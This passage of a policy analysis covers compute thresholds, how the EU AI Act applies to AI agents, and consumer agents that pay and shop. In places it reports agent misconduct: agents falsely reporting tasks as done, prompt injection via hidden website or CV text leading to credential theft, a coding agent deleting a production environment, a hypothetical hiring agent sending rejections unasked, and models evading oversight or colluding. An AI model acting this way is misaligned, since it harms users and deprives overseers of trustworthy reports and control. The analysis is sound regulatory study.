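R1 was part of a longer pattern. Caputo wrote in January 2025 that other groups, including open-source developers, had been matching the leading companies' models within a few months or years of their release. A lag of months is short compared with the time legislation can take. The EU took more than three years to turn its AI Act from a proposal into law.

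A rule that works only through the developer's server delays misuse of a new ability until someone publishes an open model with the same ability. That delay can still be valuable if software companies use it to fix the weaknesses a new model can find, but it is much less than the lasting control that account checks and bans seem to offer.

Ord argues that inference scaling makes open weights somewhat less important, because a user who downloads a model free must still pay to run it. This argument is persuasive for a company serving millions of customers, but much less so for one person with one dangerous question. At the rental price Heim and Koessler assume, $1.80 an hour for an Nvidia H100 chip, and with the chip running at half its top speed, the 10-million-token answer would cost about $1.40. Chips usually work less efficiently when generating text, but even at a tenth of that speed the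 answer would cost only about $14. Ord recognises this exception and warns that inference scaling may allow more models to reach a dangerous level on a small number of tasks.

### Thresholds as a first filter

Heim and Koessler proposed using training compute to decide which models to examine, not to measure how dangerous they are. In their scheme, a developer whose model crosses the compute threshold must notify the regulator and examine the model, and the results determine which safeguards it needs. If the model proves harmless, the developer can drop unnecessary precautions. They compare this with American environmental assessments, in which officials first check whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration and carry out a full study only if it does.

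This answers much of the criticism about models that cross the threshold but aren't dangerous, since the mistake leads only to some paperwork and testing. It is a weaker answer for dangerous models below the threshold, because nobody has to examine those models.

Heim and Koessler anticipated that developers would improve models after the main training run. They cite estimates that such improvements could be worth a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute, and suggest that regulators set the threshold about ten times lower to leave a margin. A regulator worried about the abilities of a 10^26 model would then choose 10^25, the EU's threshold. The 70-billion-parameter model would still fall just below it. They also expected the link between compute and risk to weaken gradually, without small models leaping several generations ahead. The largest runs have kept growing, which fits that view,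 but R1 already came close to the leading models while staying below the threshold.

Their advice on what to count has held up less well. They recommended measuring pre-training compute alone, because fine-tuning usually added about 1% and, except for a small robotics model, at most about 14%, and because measuring again after every adjustment seemed a waste of effort. Within about a year, according to reports cited by Ord, Elon Musk's company xAI used roughly as much compute on reinforcement learning as on pre-training for Grok 4. A count of pre-training alone would have missed about half the total. The EU and California had chosen the cumulative count, so this part of their rules still worked after the change.

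The European Commission addressed the problem of repeated measurement separately. Its *General FAQ* explains that a company modifying someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the 70-billion-parameter model, that would mean further training on about 5 trillion tokens. The rule exempts ordinary customers who adapt a model to their business, but it would also exempt anyone who fine-tunes an open model to remove its refusals, which takes far less compute.

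Regulators could adjust the filter further. Ord describes a rule with two thresholds, 10^26 FLOP of pre-training for any model and a much lower figure, perhaps 10^24, for models trained to use a lot of inference. This would catch a reasoning version of the 70-billion-parameter model, but would cause disputes over which models qualify. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, propose that developers notify the Commission when they commit resources to pre-training, and that regulators review the threshold regularly. Ansari notes that their framework covers only training and leaves inference as an open problem.

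Some critics object to using any numerical threshold. The Brussels research group CERRE (2025) regards the compute thresholds as a significant departure from the technologically neutral approach of the original AI Act. That description is fair, but without a threshold, a regulator would have to decide model by model which ones to examine.

The Act keeps some of that discretion as a backup. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could still decide to place ESM3, a biology model, in the systemic-risk tier, even though it was trained with 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU threshold. The American executive order handled such models more automatically, with a separate threshold for biological models set at a tenth of ESM3's training compute.

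California has no such backup. In May 2024 the state senate passed an earlier bill, SB 1047, that would have covered any model likely to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. Legislators later replaced that clause with a minimum training cost of $100 million, and the governor vetoed the bill. SB 53 excludes models below the compute threshold, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists among the changes made to meet opponents' concerns.

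The same 70-billion-parameter model would therefore stay outside SB 53's duties for frontier models in California, however well it performs with heavy inference. In the EU, the Commission can bring it into the upper tier, and a developer that follows the code of practice must then take inference compute into account. But someone must first notice the model and test it with enough inference to reveal what it can do.

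## Agents under the EU AI Act, 2025 to 2026

Training compute roughly indicates what a model can do when its developer finishes building it. Much of an agent's risk arises later, when a software company gives the model tools and a customer gives it accounts and permissions. In 2026, two teams of specialists examined how well the EU AI Act handles this later risk. One concluded that lawmakers had written the Act for a different kind of product, and the other that the Act already covers agents but some agents can't meet its requirements.

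### Two readings of one law

Gardhouse and colleagues find three unstated assumptions in the Act: that a system has clear boundaries when it reaches the market, that its risks then stay fairly stable, and that lawmakers can divide responsibility among distinct human roles. But a customer may connect new tools to an agent long after buying it, and the agent may behave differently as it stores information about earlier work. Three different firms may run the model, the agent program and the outside service that together produce a harmful result.

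Their main illustration is an experiment in which Anthropic had its AI model, Claude, run a vending machine in the company's office. Claude found suppliers and adjusted its stock, but it also sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to staff who asked. Months later, an improved version did much better in Anthropic's offices, but at the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal* the same system lost over $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. One small trial is limited evidence, but it shows how a system can succeed in one setting and fail in another.

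*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) starts from the Act's definition of an AI system, which covers machine-based systems with "varying levels of autonomy" that may adapt after deployment and whose outputs can influence physical or virtual environments. An agent fits every part of this definition. The Act has no separate category for agents, which Nannini and colleagues regard as deliberate, since lawmakers would otherwise have to revise the definition whenever the technology changed. The paper maps nine common types of agent, most of which use a language model that calls on tools. The Act's heaviest duties apply to an agent that screens CVs, while only transparency duties apply to one that summarises meeting notes.

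The two readings are compatible, because the Act can cover an agent yet impose duties that do little good. The main difference is that, when an agent doesn't fit a requirement, Gardhouse and colleagues want the EU to govern agents differently, while Nannini and colleagues expect companies to build agents that comply.

### How an agent becomes high-risk

An agent can become high-risk under Article 6 by the same two routes as any other system. The first route is for regulated products, and could cover a clinical agent that suggests diagnoses if it meets the definition of a medical device. The second is for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, and would cover an agent that ranks job applicants. *AI Act*, the European Commission's overview of the law, gives CV-sorting software as an example of such a use.

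Annex III is hard to apply to a general-purpose agent because its seller may never have chosen a purpose for it. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, draft guidelines that the Commission published on 19 May 2026 treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider explicitly excludes high-risk uses in all of its instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer is not enough if other materials show that such uses are feasible and foreseeable. This approach is similar to the rule that member states agreed on in 2022 and negotiators later dropped.

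Classification may still be difficult. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a 2023 study by the AppliedAI Initiative in which experts could not conclusively classify nearly 40% of 106 AI uses. That study predates the final Act, but similar doubts arise with agents. For example, it is unclear whether an agent that trains a company's staff on the job counts as vocational training, which is on the list.

### An office agent in three steps

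Suppose an engineering firm with 300 employees buys an office agent from a software company, which built it on a hosted model from a large developer. The model is above the EU's compute threshold, so the developer has the systemic-risk duties throughout. The software company is the agent's provider, and the engineering firm, as the employer, is the deployer. The high-risk duties in the table do not apply until December 2027.

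| What the agent does | Model developer | Software company | Employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts letters | Documents and evaluates the model, manages systemic risk | Discloses that people are dealing with AI, marks generated text | Has few duties under the Act, but must follow privacy law |
| Ranks applicants, where the software company left hiring open | Same duties, including information for the software company | Has all the duties of a high-risk provider | Assigns competent overseers, monitors the agent, keeps logs, informs applicants |
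| Ranks applicants, where the software company excluded hiring | Same duties | May have no further duties | Has the duties of both provider and deployer |
| Changes its own workflow | Same duties, including for loss of control | If it is the provider, must detect the change and decide whether to reassess the agent | Monitors the agent and suspends it if risks appear |

At first the agent only drafts letters and emails. Annex III does not list office correspondence, so if the software company has properly excluded high-risk uses, it has only transparency duties. The company must ensure that people who deal with the agent know it is an AI system, and it must mark generated text so that other software can detect it. Nannini and colleagues extend the first duty to people who receive the agent's emails, since they may not know that an AI system is involved.

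The transparency duties took effect on 2 August 2026. Piñeiro (2026) reported in *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores* that the Commission had issued guidelines on them on 20 July, less than two weeks earlier. According to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), certain content-generating systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply with the marking duty.

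The office manager then uploads 400 job applications and asks the agent to rank them. Recruitment is on the Annex III list, so this is a high-risk use even though nobody has altered the software. Responsibility depends on how the software company described its product. If the description did not rule out hiring, the draft guidelines imply that the company was selling a high-risk system, so it should have met all the high-risk requirements before the first sale. If the description clearly excluded hiring, the employer has changed the agent's purpose, and Article 25 makes the employer the provider.

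An amendment of June 2026 details the help that the original provider owes a customer in this position: technical documentation, disclosure of known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. The duty does not apply if the original provider "clearly specified" that nobody should adapt the system for high-risk use. One well-drafted exclusion could therefore keep the software company's product out of the high-risk tier and free the company from helping a customer who ignores the exclusion.

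Like the schoolteacher in Boine and Rolnick's example, the employer would then have a provider's duties for a system it did not build. This is partly fair, since the employer ignored its supplier's terms. But an ordinary engineering firm could hardly comply with those duties and would do better to buy a tool made for hiring.

Finally, the manager tells the agent to reduce the staff time spent on hiring. Over the next month, the agent switches between two search tools that its provider documented. It also records which applicants the managers interview and uses this information in later rankings. Then it begins sending rejection letters to applicants in the bottom half of each list, using the email access it received for its first task.

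The Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", a change that the provider did not foresee in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. Nannini and colleagues would not count an agent's choice between documented tools if the provider had tested and assessed it. Retraining the agent on new data after release could count. The notes and the rejection letters resemble emergent drift, which Nannini and colleagues consider the hardest case. In emergent drift, an agent accumulates memory or combines permitted tools in ways that its provider did not anticipate.

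It is unclear who would be responsible for this change. Article 25 treats anyone who makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system as a new provider, but no one at either firm decided to make this one. The test for software changes in the Commission's general guide to EU product rules requires, among other things, that someone supplies the modified product or puts it into service. That is easy to check for an update, which has a release date, but the office agent changed gradually within a single installation. Nannini and colleagues call this mismatch "the deepest structural tension in the current regulatory framework".

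Nannini and colleagues argue that a provider must at least be able to trace drift in an agent's behaviour. The provider should save versions of the agent's tools, memory and rules at set intervals, compare its behaviour with what was originally assessed, and reassess the agent when the difference exceeds a set limit. A provider that can't do this can't show that the agent still meets the requirements for oversight, accuracy, robustness and logging. They conclude that high-risk agents with untraceable drift cannot currently be placed on the EU market.

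In April 2026 they called this "the current legal position, not a future regulatory risk". That was an overstatement even then, because the duties for Annex III systems were not due to begin until August. Their conclusion is more convincing as an account of what the requirements mean, but it does not rule out every hiring agent. The software company could limit the agent to a fixed list of tools, clear its memory after each recruitment round, and leave an employee to send the letters.

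### Oversight of a system that acts first

Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively during use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output, override or reverse it, and halt the system safely with a "stop" button or something similar.

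Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that this is feasible for many agents. If the office agent ranks applicants and waits, a recruiter can ignore the ranking, but if it has already sent 200 rejections, a stop button can only prevent further ones. An automatic shutdown works only if someone has specified the danger signs in advance, and the system can return to an earlier state only if the agent's actions are reversible.

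Nannini and colleagues see controls outside the model as part of the solution. A model may disregard an instruction not to send letters, for example because an applicant has hidden a contrary instruction in a CV. An email connection that allows drafting but not sending prevents this whatever the model does. Nannini and colleagues would also require a way to intervene in real time, such as a confirmation prompt, for irreversible actions whose risk would otherwise be unacceptable. While rejection letters await confirmation, the agent could continue with tasks that don't depend on the answer, such as scheduling interviews.

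This would prevent unauthorised rejections, but it would not make the recruiter's approval meaningful. Nannini and colleagues cite a warning by the legal scholar Fink that the overseer may become a "liability sponge", blamed for failures they had no realistic way to prevent. The recruiter also cannot rely on the agent's own account of its work. In tests by Shapira and colleagues, which Nannini and colleagues also describe, agents reported completing tasks when the state of the underlying systems showed otherwise.

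The employer's duties as deployer are lighter. It must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to competent people with the necessary training and authority, monitor the agent and keep its logs. It must suspend an agent that endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. It must also tell applicants about the agent and explain the agent's role in decisions that significantly affect them.

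Gardhouse and colleagues object that deployers have no clear duty to implement the oversight measures that providers specify, even though deployers may have the most control over an agent in use. The gap may be narrower, because deployers must take technical and organisational measures to use a system as instructed. An employer that switched off an approval step required by the instructions would probably breach that duty. A breach would be much harder to show if the instructions only recommended "appropriate supervision".

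### Performance, misuse, privacy and equity

Gardhouse and colleagues find similar problems in four other areas. On performance, Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and consistent. Accuracy is a useful measure for image-recognition software because people can label the right answers beforehand. But an agent that allocates scarce housing assistance must balance efficiency, fairness and local priorities, so there may be no single correct decision. Robustness suits agents better, but the Act mainly links it to technical faults and backup systems, and an agent with no technical fault may still pursue its goal in a way nobody wanted.

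The Act's separate requirement for continuous risk management could catch some of these failures, but it covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or by providing technical information. It may therefore miss harms that emerge only when an agent interacts with people and systems its provider did not anticipate.

The attacks listed in Article 15 include corrupted training data and inputs designed to cause a model to make mistakes. Attackers have since used instructions hidden on a website to make Google's Antigravity agent steal a user's login details and code. The criticism is weaker for misuse because the list is not exhaustive. Nannini and colleagues also read the article as requiring providers to limit an agent's access rights, which would reduce the damage from such an attack.

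The Act's data rules mainly concern training and test data, which a provider can check before release, but an agent keeps collecting personal data as it works. An office agent might read about an employee's illness in an email and later use this information when suggesting who should lead a project. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already limits such reuse. In February 2026, the Spanish data protection authority published guidance confirming that a firm that deploys an agent and determines its purposes remains legally responsible for how the agent handles data.

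Equity is a more serious gap in the hiring example. Some deployers must assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before using it, mainly public bodies, private providers of public services, and firms assessing credit or insurance risks. A private employer ranking applicants is exempt. Amazon once abandoned a recruitment tool because the tool had learned from past hiring to mark down CVs that mentioned women's activities. The office agent could develop a similar bias from its notes on managers' choices, and those notes did not exist when the provider checked its data. Gardhouse and colleagues also worry that people with money and technical skill will gain most from agents, a problem the Act addresses mostly through non-binding provisions.

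### What the code of practice requires

The code of practice for general-purpose models deals with agents more directly than the Act does. Developers of models with systemic risk must assess at least four risks, which are cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They must test a model with tools and supporting software as well as with single questions, and consider how others might foreseeably build it into larger systems. Under the code, they should also consider whether a model can evade human oversight or collude with other AI systems. If the risk is unacceptable, they must restrict the model or hold it back until they have added safeguards and reassessed it.

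The code is less specific about which safeguards to use. It mentions ways to identify agents and monitor incidents, but lets developers decide whether they are suitable. Gardhouse and colleagues think that filters and refusals work better against a single dangerous request than against harm that builds up over many ordinary steps. The office agent's unfair rejections would probably not qualify as a systemic risk. The code is also voluntary. When Gardhouse and colleagues wrote, it had 24 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but Meta had refused to sign.

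In *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents*, Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026) ask the Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, to clarify what a developer must do about foreseeable uses of its models in agents, and which measures against loss of control would be enough. They also ask who is responsible when several agents together cause harm although no single model output was harmful.

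### Who knows and who controls

Other kinds of regulation face the same difficulty. Reed and colleagues point out that regulators expect a firm using an agent to have knowledge and control, much of which lies with its suppliers. A supplier may keep what it knows confidential, or may not realise it has created a risk. Some risks arise only when several suppliers' products work together. In the example, the ranking function and the email access were each fairly harmless until the agent combined them.

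A regulator might respond by treating the agent like an employee, whose conduct the firm must answer for. But Reed and colleagues consider agents less predictable than employees. An agent may tolerate risks that the firm would not, and its explanation of a decision may be unrelated to how it made that decision. Treating the agent as a machine also leaves the firm's responsibility unclear, because legal responsibility for a machine's failure generally depends on whether the firm could have foreseen it and what precautions it took.

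Reed and colleagues would keep the user primarily responsible but give suppliers a share of the responsibility based on their contribution, knowledge and ability to prevent harm. The AI Act already does some of this by dividing duties among model developers, providers and deployers. But it largely leaves out companies that make the outside tools an agent uses. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the Act relies mainly on contracts to obtain information from these companies.

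### The case against regulating artifacts

Gardhouse and colleagues call the Act "artifact-centric" because it regulates models and systems as separate objects with identifiable risks. An agent's risk also depends on its surroundings. The office agent becomes more dangerous when it gains access to the company's bank account, but it stays in the same legal tier unless its purpose changes. Gardhouse and colleagues recommend that regulators pay more attention to tools, permissions and interfaces, and make more use of contract, tort and financial law.

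In practice, this is close to the advice of Nannini and colleagues, who tell providers to start by listing everything an agent can do, the data and systems it uses, and the people it affects. The disagreement matters most for agents that are not high-risk. According to Gardhouse and Oueslati, Amazon's coding agent Kiro deleted a live production environment in December 2025 and caused a 13-hour regional outage of the company's cloud service. The AI Act ordinarily imposes only transparency duties on coding agents, and telling people that Kiro was an AI system would not have prevented the outage.

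Nannini and colleagues acknowledge that the EU's general product safety rules probably do not cover stand-alone software. The Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for digital products, does cover it, but addresses attacks and unauthorised access, not harm from an agent's normal operation. This gap supports the criticism by Gardhouse and colleagues, since an agent can meet the AI Act's definition of an AI system even though almost no safety duties apply to it.

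### The postponement of the high-risk duties

EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) reported that the Commission and national authorities began enforcing the Act on 2 August 2026. The duties for Annex III systems were due to start that day, but EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported that the Council gave final approval to amendments on 29 June. The Annex III duties now begin on 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned, and the duties for AI in regulated products begin on 2 August 2028.

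One official reason was the lack of harmonised standards. According to the European Parliament, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

The delay is defensible because, without standards, the software company would have to guess how much oversight or accuracy is enough. It also gives the standards bodies time to address agents explicitly, as Gardhouse and Oueslati recommend, and to catch up on research. Nannini and colleagues found that important research on attacks against agents had appeared too late for the cybersecurity standard's working drafts.

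Until December 2027, the employer in the example can rank applicants without the AI Act's high-risk safeguards. Applicants still have some protection from discrimination law and from the GDPR, which restricts significant decisions made entirely by automated means.

METR's estimate of AI progress gives a rough idea of what the sixteen-month delay could mean. If the time horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would become about 22 times longer over that period, compared with five to six times longer at the older pace of six to seven months per doubling. Starting from the 27 hours that METR reported in November 2026, the time horizon would reach about 290 hours, or seven working weeks, by 2 December 2027 at the faster pace, and roughly 90 to 115 hours at the slower one.

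These figures are extrapolations, and nobody knows whether either pace will last. They also concern mainly software tasks with checkable answers, so they do not predict how well an agent will judge job applicants. Still, they suggest that the agents on sale when the duties begin may handle much longer tasks than the agents that standards bodies could study in 2026.

### Guidance on agents by late 2026

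The Commission has explained parts of the Act that affect agents, including in its guidelines on high-risk systems and transparency. Its online help service confirms that agents are AI systems, and that a model's autonomy and tool use can help determine whether it poses systemic risk. It also describes the Act's bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities as particularly relevant to agents. But Nannini and colleagues found that the service described its remarks on agents as preliminary, and that the AI Office had issued no specific guidance on agents by early 2026.

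Staffing may be part of the reason. The AI Office had 125 staff in late 2025, spread across six units that also had many other tasks. Gardhouse and colleagues compare this with METR, which had 30 people working almost entirely on the risks of agents.

No guidelines dedicated to agents appear to have followed by late November 2026. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Act's Advisory Forum, a body of commercial and non-commercial representatives, discussed agents and AI companions as possible subjects for future advice at its second meeting on 16 November.

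## Agents that shop, pay and browse for people, 2025 to 2026

By the autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Meta both offered consumers personal agents that run errands through the customer's own accounts. Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* reported in December that OpenAI's agents, called Dots, can browse the web, send email and make purchases on their own initiative, and that OpenAI had just opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month. CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026) cited chief executive Mark Zuckerberg as saying that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts for Meta's agent, Muse, within a month and a half, though that figure doesn't measure how many gave it a bank card.

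*The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a study of AI in retail finance for Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, reports that agents initiated 120 million transactions through the Chinese payment service Alipay in one week of February 2026.

A chat product can recommend a train, but an agent can also book it. In one of the review's examples, a customer asks an agent to book a train from London to Cardiff that evening. The agent checks the customer's diary, works out whether they can reach the station in time, and pays for the ticket. Mills grades such services by what the human still has to do. At the lower levels, a person uses the AI as a tool, works alongside it or takes its advice. At the fourth level, the person approves what the agent has prepared, and at the fifth, they only watch while it acts within agreed limits.

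The EU AI Act imposes little more than transparency duties on most agents of this kind, so older laws on payments and computer misuse, and newer ones on chatbots, matter more. Many of these laws rest on the assumption that a person is operating the computer.

### Who pays for the wrong ticket

Suppose a customer connects a debit card to an agent and asks for a flight to Lisbon in the second week of June, for no more than $950. The agent buys a non-refundable $900 ticket for the second week of July. The card details are valid and nobody has hacked anything. The customer notices four days later.

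In the United States, Regulation E, which implements a 1978 law, covers debit cards and electronic bank transfers. Its main protection is against "unauthorized" transfers, those that someone other than the customer starts without actual authority and that bring the customer no benefit. A customer who reports a stolen card within two business days of learning of the theft loses at most $50. The limit then rises to $500, and a customer who takes more than 60 days to report a fraudulent payment on a bank statement can lose whatever the thief takes after the 60 days.

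The wrong ticket almost certainly falls outside this protection. The definition excludes transfers by a person to whom the customer gave the card or its codes, until the customer tells the bank that this person may no longer use them. Under the official commentary, the customer is fully liable when a relative or co-worker exceeds the customer's permission. A bank could argue that an agent is in the co-worker's position, or that software isn't a person, so the customer made the purchase with a tool. The customer loses $900 either way. Under the first argument, switching off the agent's permission in an app would not end the customer's liability for later purchases, because the notice has to reach the bank.

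Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive, and the British rules derived from it, banks must normally use "strong customer authentication" for online payments, which American law does not require. The customer proves their identity with at least two of three things: something they know (such as a password), something they have (such as a phone) and something they are (such as a fingerprint). This produces a code, which for an online purchase must be tied to the exact amount and the payee.

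If the agent fills the basket and the customer approves the payment on a phone, the screen shows $900 and the name of the airline but does not have to show the travel date. If the agent chose the wrong date, the customer has still consented to the payment and bears the loss, even though strong authentication worked as legislators intended.

The outcome is less certain if the agent pays on its own. A European bank must generally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. If the bank did not ask for strong authentication, the customer bears none of the loss unless they acted fraudulently. Both rules depend on whether the customer's earlier instruction counts as consent to this payment. A standing permission to buy flights for up to $950 probably does, and the bank cannot tell whether the customer wanted to fly in June or July. A separate refund right covers seller-initiated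 payments when the customer had not agreed an exact amount, but only if the amount is higher than the customer could reasonably expect. That right would not apply here because the error was in the date, not the price.

Some customers will give an agent their banking password and let it read the one-time codes sent by text message. The bank's records would then show an authenticated purchase. European law does not treat such a record as conclusive proof of consent, but customers who share codes may be found grossly negligent, which removes the usual cap on their losses.

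| What happens | US debit card | EU payment account |
|---|---|---|
| Agent buys the wrong ticket within its spending limit | Customer bears the loss | Customer, probably |
| Customer approves the price on a phone without seeing the date | Customer | Customer |
| Agent keeps buying after the customer has told the bank to stop | Bank, probably | Bank |
| Thief uses stolen card details | Bank, above $50 if the customer reports quickly | Bank, above €50 at most |
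| Hidden text on a website makes the agent pay a thief | Unclear, since the customer gave the agent access willingly | Bank, if the customer's permission did not cover the payment and they were not grossly negligent |

The customer will also struggle to undo the purchase. Reed and colleagues cite a United Nations model law that makes the user of an automated contracting system responsible for its transactions, unless the other party knew or should have realised that the system was acting in an unintended way. A ticket for July looks normal to an airline, so this exception would probably not apply. Airlines selling in the United States must generally let customers either hold a fare or cancel a booking free of charge for 24 hours, provided the flight is at least a week away. That helps customers who check their bookings within a day, but someone who delegated the booking to avoid thinking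 about it may not.

Payment law mainly divides losses between customers and their banks. It gives no specific role to the company that supplied the agent, unless that company is a licensed payment firm. Any claim against the supplier depends on its terms and on consumer law.

### An approver who is not there

Mills concludes that the British payments rulebook "was written with a human approver (not AI agents) in mind". Open banking, which lets other firms see and use a customer's bank account with permission, has the same limitation. The permission is limited in scope and time, and the customer can revoke it. But someone must click "approve", which doesn't suit an agent that may act days or weeks later. Britain also has no register of agents, so a bank cannot readily tell whether a request comes from a genuine agent or an impostor.

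Mills expects firms such as banks to require customers to confirm every step with them directly if they can't determine who should bear a loss caused by someone else's agent. Customers would then still have to approve each step themselves, which would remove much of the reason for having an agent.

Payment companies are trying to prevent this with technical limits. Mastercard and Visa are piloting agent payments, and firms are developing special payment tokens, spending controls and records that link each transaction to an agent and a permission. These measures would do a lot to prevent theft and runaway spending but little to help the Lisbon traveller, because a token limited to airlines and $950 would also have allowed the July ticket. The permission would have to include the travel dates, in a form that the airline's or the bank's software could check.

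### Whether an agent may enter the shop

An agent can buy a ticket only if the seller's website doesn't block it. Website owners long relied on robots.txt, a file listing pages that automated visitors should not access, and on software that detects visitors behaving unlike humans. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) describes how agents got past both. Some early agents ignored robots.txt. Newer ones can control an ordinary browser where the customer is already logged in, which makes their visits look very much like the customer's own.

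Platforms have therefore turned to law. Amazon, WhatsApp and the *New York Times* restrict automated access in their terms of service, and a platform can sue when those terms are breached. American platforms can also invoke the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a 1980s law that forbids access to a computer "without authorization", though courts have narrowed it. In litigation between LinkedIn and the data company hiQ, judges held that collecting public pages without logging in did not breach the act, but they also upheld LinkedIn's right to ban automated access in its terms. That ruling gives little protection to shopping agents, which have to log in to buy anything.

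An older claim, trespass to chattels, requires a platform to show harm to its property. In 2000, a court stopped a company whose software generated about 1.5% of eBay's daily traffic. In 2003, California's highest court rejected a similar claim by Intel over mass emails that had not damaged or impaired its servers. A single customer's agent would rarely impose a measurable burden, but Pattison and colleagues think reports of heavy agent traffic could strengthen such claims.

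The leading case is Amazon's November 2025 lawsuit against the AI company Perplexity, whose Comet browser includes an agent that can shop in a customer's Amazon account. The federal court in northern California granted Amazon a preliminary injunction. Pattison and colleagues see a standard emerging from the case that requires an agent to have permission from both the user and the platform. The injunction reflects the judge's early view of who is likely to win, and the law was still unsettled in July 2026.

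If courts adopt that standard, computer-misuse law would treat the agent as a third party that needs separate permission to be on the site, even though payment law would treat its purchase in the same browsing session as the customer's own act. The customer would therefore have to pay for a mistaken purchase.

### Three principles and the platforms' reply

Pattison and colleagues propose to settle these disputes with three principles:

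- Delegation: people who may use a service should ordinarily be able to use it through an agent that they have authorised and that can prove it.
- Transparency: platforms should disclose which agents they block and why, and agents should identify themselves and show that someone has authorised them. Where a person could browse anonymously, the agent would not have to name its user.
- Proportional restriction: a platform may restrict agents only to prevent a concrete harm, and only by the least restrictive means that works.

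The case for delegation is that an agent, like a browser, exercises a right the customer already has, and websites don't normally choose their visitors' browsers. Platforms do forbid customers to share accounts with other people, but Pattison and colleagues answer that a human borrower gets something they would otherwise have had to pay for, whereas an agent would never have been a customer itself. That argument is convincing for the software but less so for the company that supplies it, which may earn subscription fees from access to Amazon's catalogue and learn what Amazon's customers buy. They would treat gathering training data on the side as a breach of the customer's authority, but a platform could hardly detect it.

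Under the third principle, fraud, server costs, other people's privacy and the sale of controlled substances could all justify limits on agents. A support group could ask to stay human-only. Protecting a platform's own agent from competition would not justify limits.

Platforms' first objection is that agents are expensive to serve. Some told Pattison and colleagues that an agent answering one query can generate 20 times the traffic of a human visitor, and heavy automated traffic makes abuse harder to spot. Pattison and colleagues reply that most of the extra load still comes from programs collecting training data, which their principles would not protect. That is a fair reply for 2026, but it depends on agents remaining a small share of traffic.

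The other objection is that agents may never show anyone the advertising that pays for much of the web. Pattison and colleagues compare agents with ad-blocking software, which users may lawfully install. They also expect agents to make tiny payments for content practical, since an agent could decide whether an article is worth a few cents. But they admit they have no comprehensive plan for funding the web. The comparison with ad blockers also understates the platforms' problem, because a person using an ad blocker still visits the page and may be tempted by something else in the shop.

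The principles also depend on one another. An agent that identifies itself is easy to block, so a law that required identification without a right of access would penalise agents that identify themselves and reward those that pose as humans. Pattison and colleagues consider transparency the most plausible subject for American legislation. They would require agents to identify themselves and platforms to disclose their restrictions, and they suggest that the Federal Trade Commission could already treat secret blocking as deceptive. Disclosure would help customers who can switch to another shop, but a customer who needs a particular airline's website would learn only why the agent had failed.

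### Chatbot laws and the personal agent

California's SB 243, signed in October 2025 and in effect since January 2026, is about conversation. It defines a companion chatbot as an AI system with a natural-language interface that gives adaptive, human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by showing human-like features and sustaining a relationship over multiple interactions. The definition excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service, productivity or technical assistance, as well as some video-game characters and simple voice assistants.

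A personal agent may well meet this definition. It converses, remembers its user from week to week and, if the underlying model can discuss personal problems in a friendly way, is arguably "capable" of meeting social needs, whatever its supplier intended. The productivity exclusion applies to bots used *only* for such purposes, and many customers will also chat with the agent that books their flights. A purchasing agent that works through forms and has no persona would fall outside the definition. New York's companion law is narrower. It covers systems designed to simulate a human-like relationship, partly by asking unprompted questions about emotions, so it would not cover an agent that asks only about seat preferences.

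The duties matter more than the classification. Under SB 243, an operator must tell users that they are dealing with AI if a reasonable person could be misled, and must maintain a protocol for conversations about suicide. If it knows a user is a minor, it must also take measures against sexually explicit material and remind the user at least every three hours to take a break. Users harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. These rules make sense for a lonely teenager talking to a chatbot, and the suicide protocol is just as useful when the chatbot can also shop. But none of them covers purchases, permissions or messages to third parties. An operator could comply in full while its agent empties a sixteen-year-old's savings account. This is a real example of the misdirected duty in the imaginary Chat Services Act.

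Since 2019, California law has prohibited using a bot to deceive someone in the state about the bot's artificial identity in order to encourage a purchase or sale. This could apply to an agent that haggles with a private seller while posing as a human. But the law defines a bot as an automated account in which substantially all the activity is not the result of a person, so an agent that writes from its owner's ordinary email account may not qualify.

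### "Not an excuse for poor compliance"

British regulators hold that existing law still applies to AI agents. Four of them work together in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF): the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the Information Commission's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, and Ofcom, the communications regulator. Their joint statement of 30 October, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (DRCF, 2026), explains how current legal frameworks apply to personal agents and how the four will coordinate as use of these agents grows.

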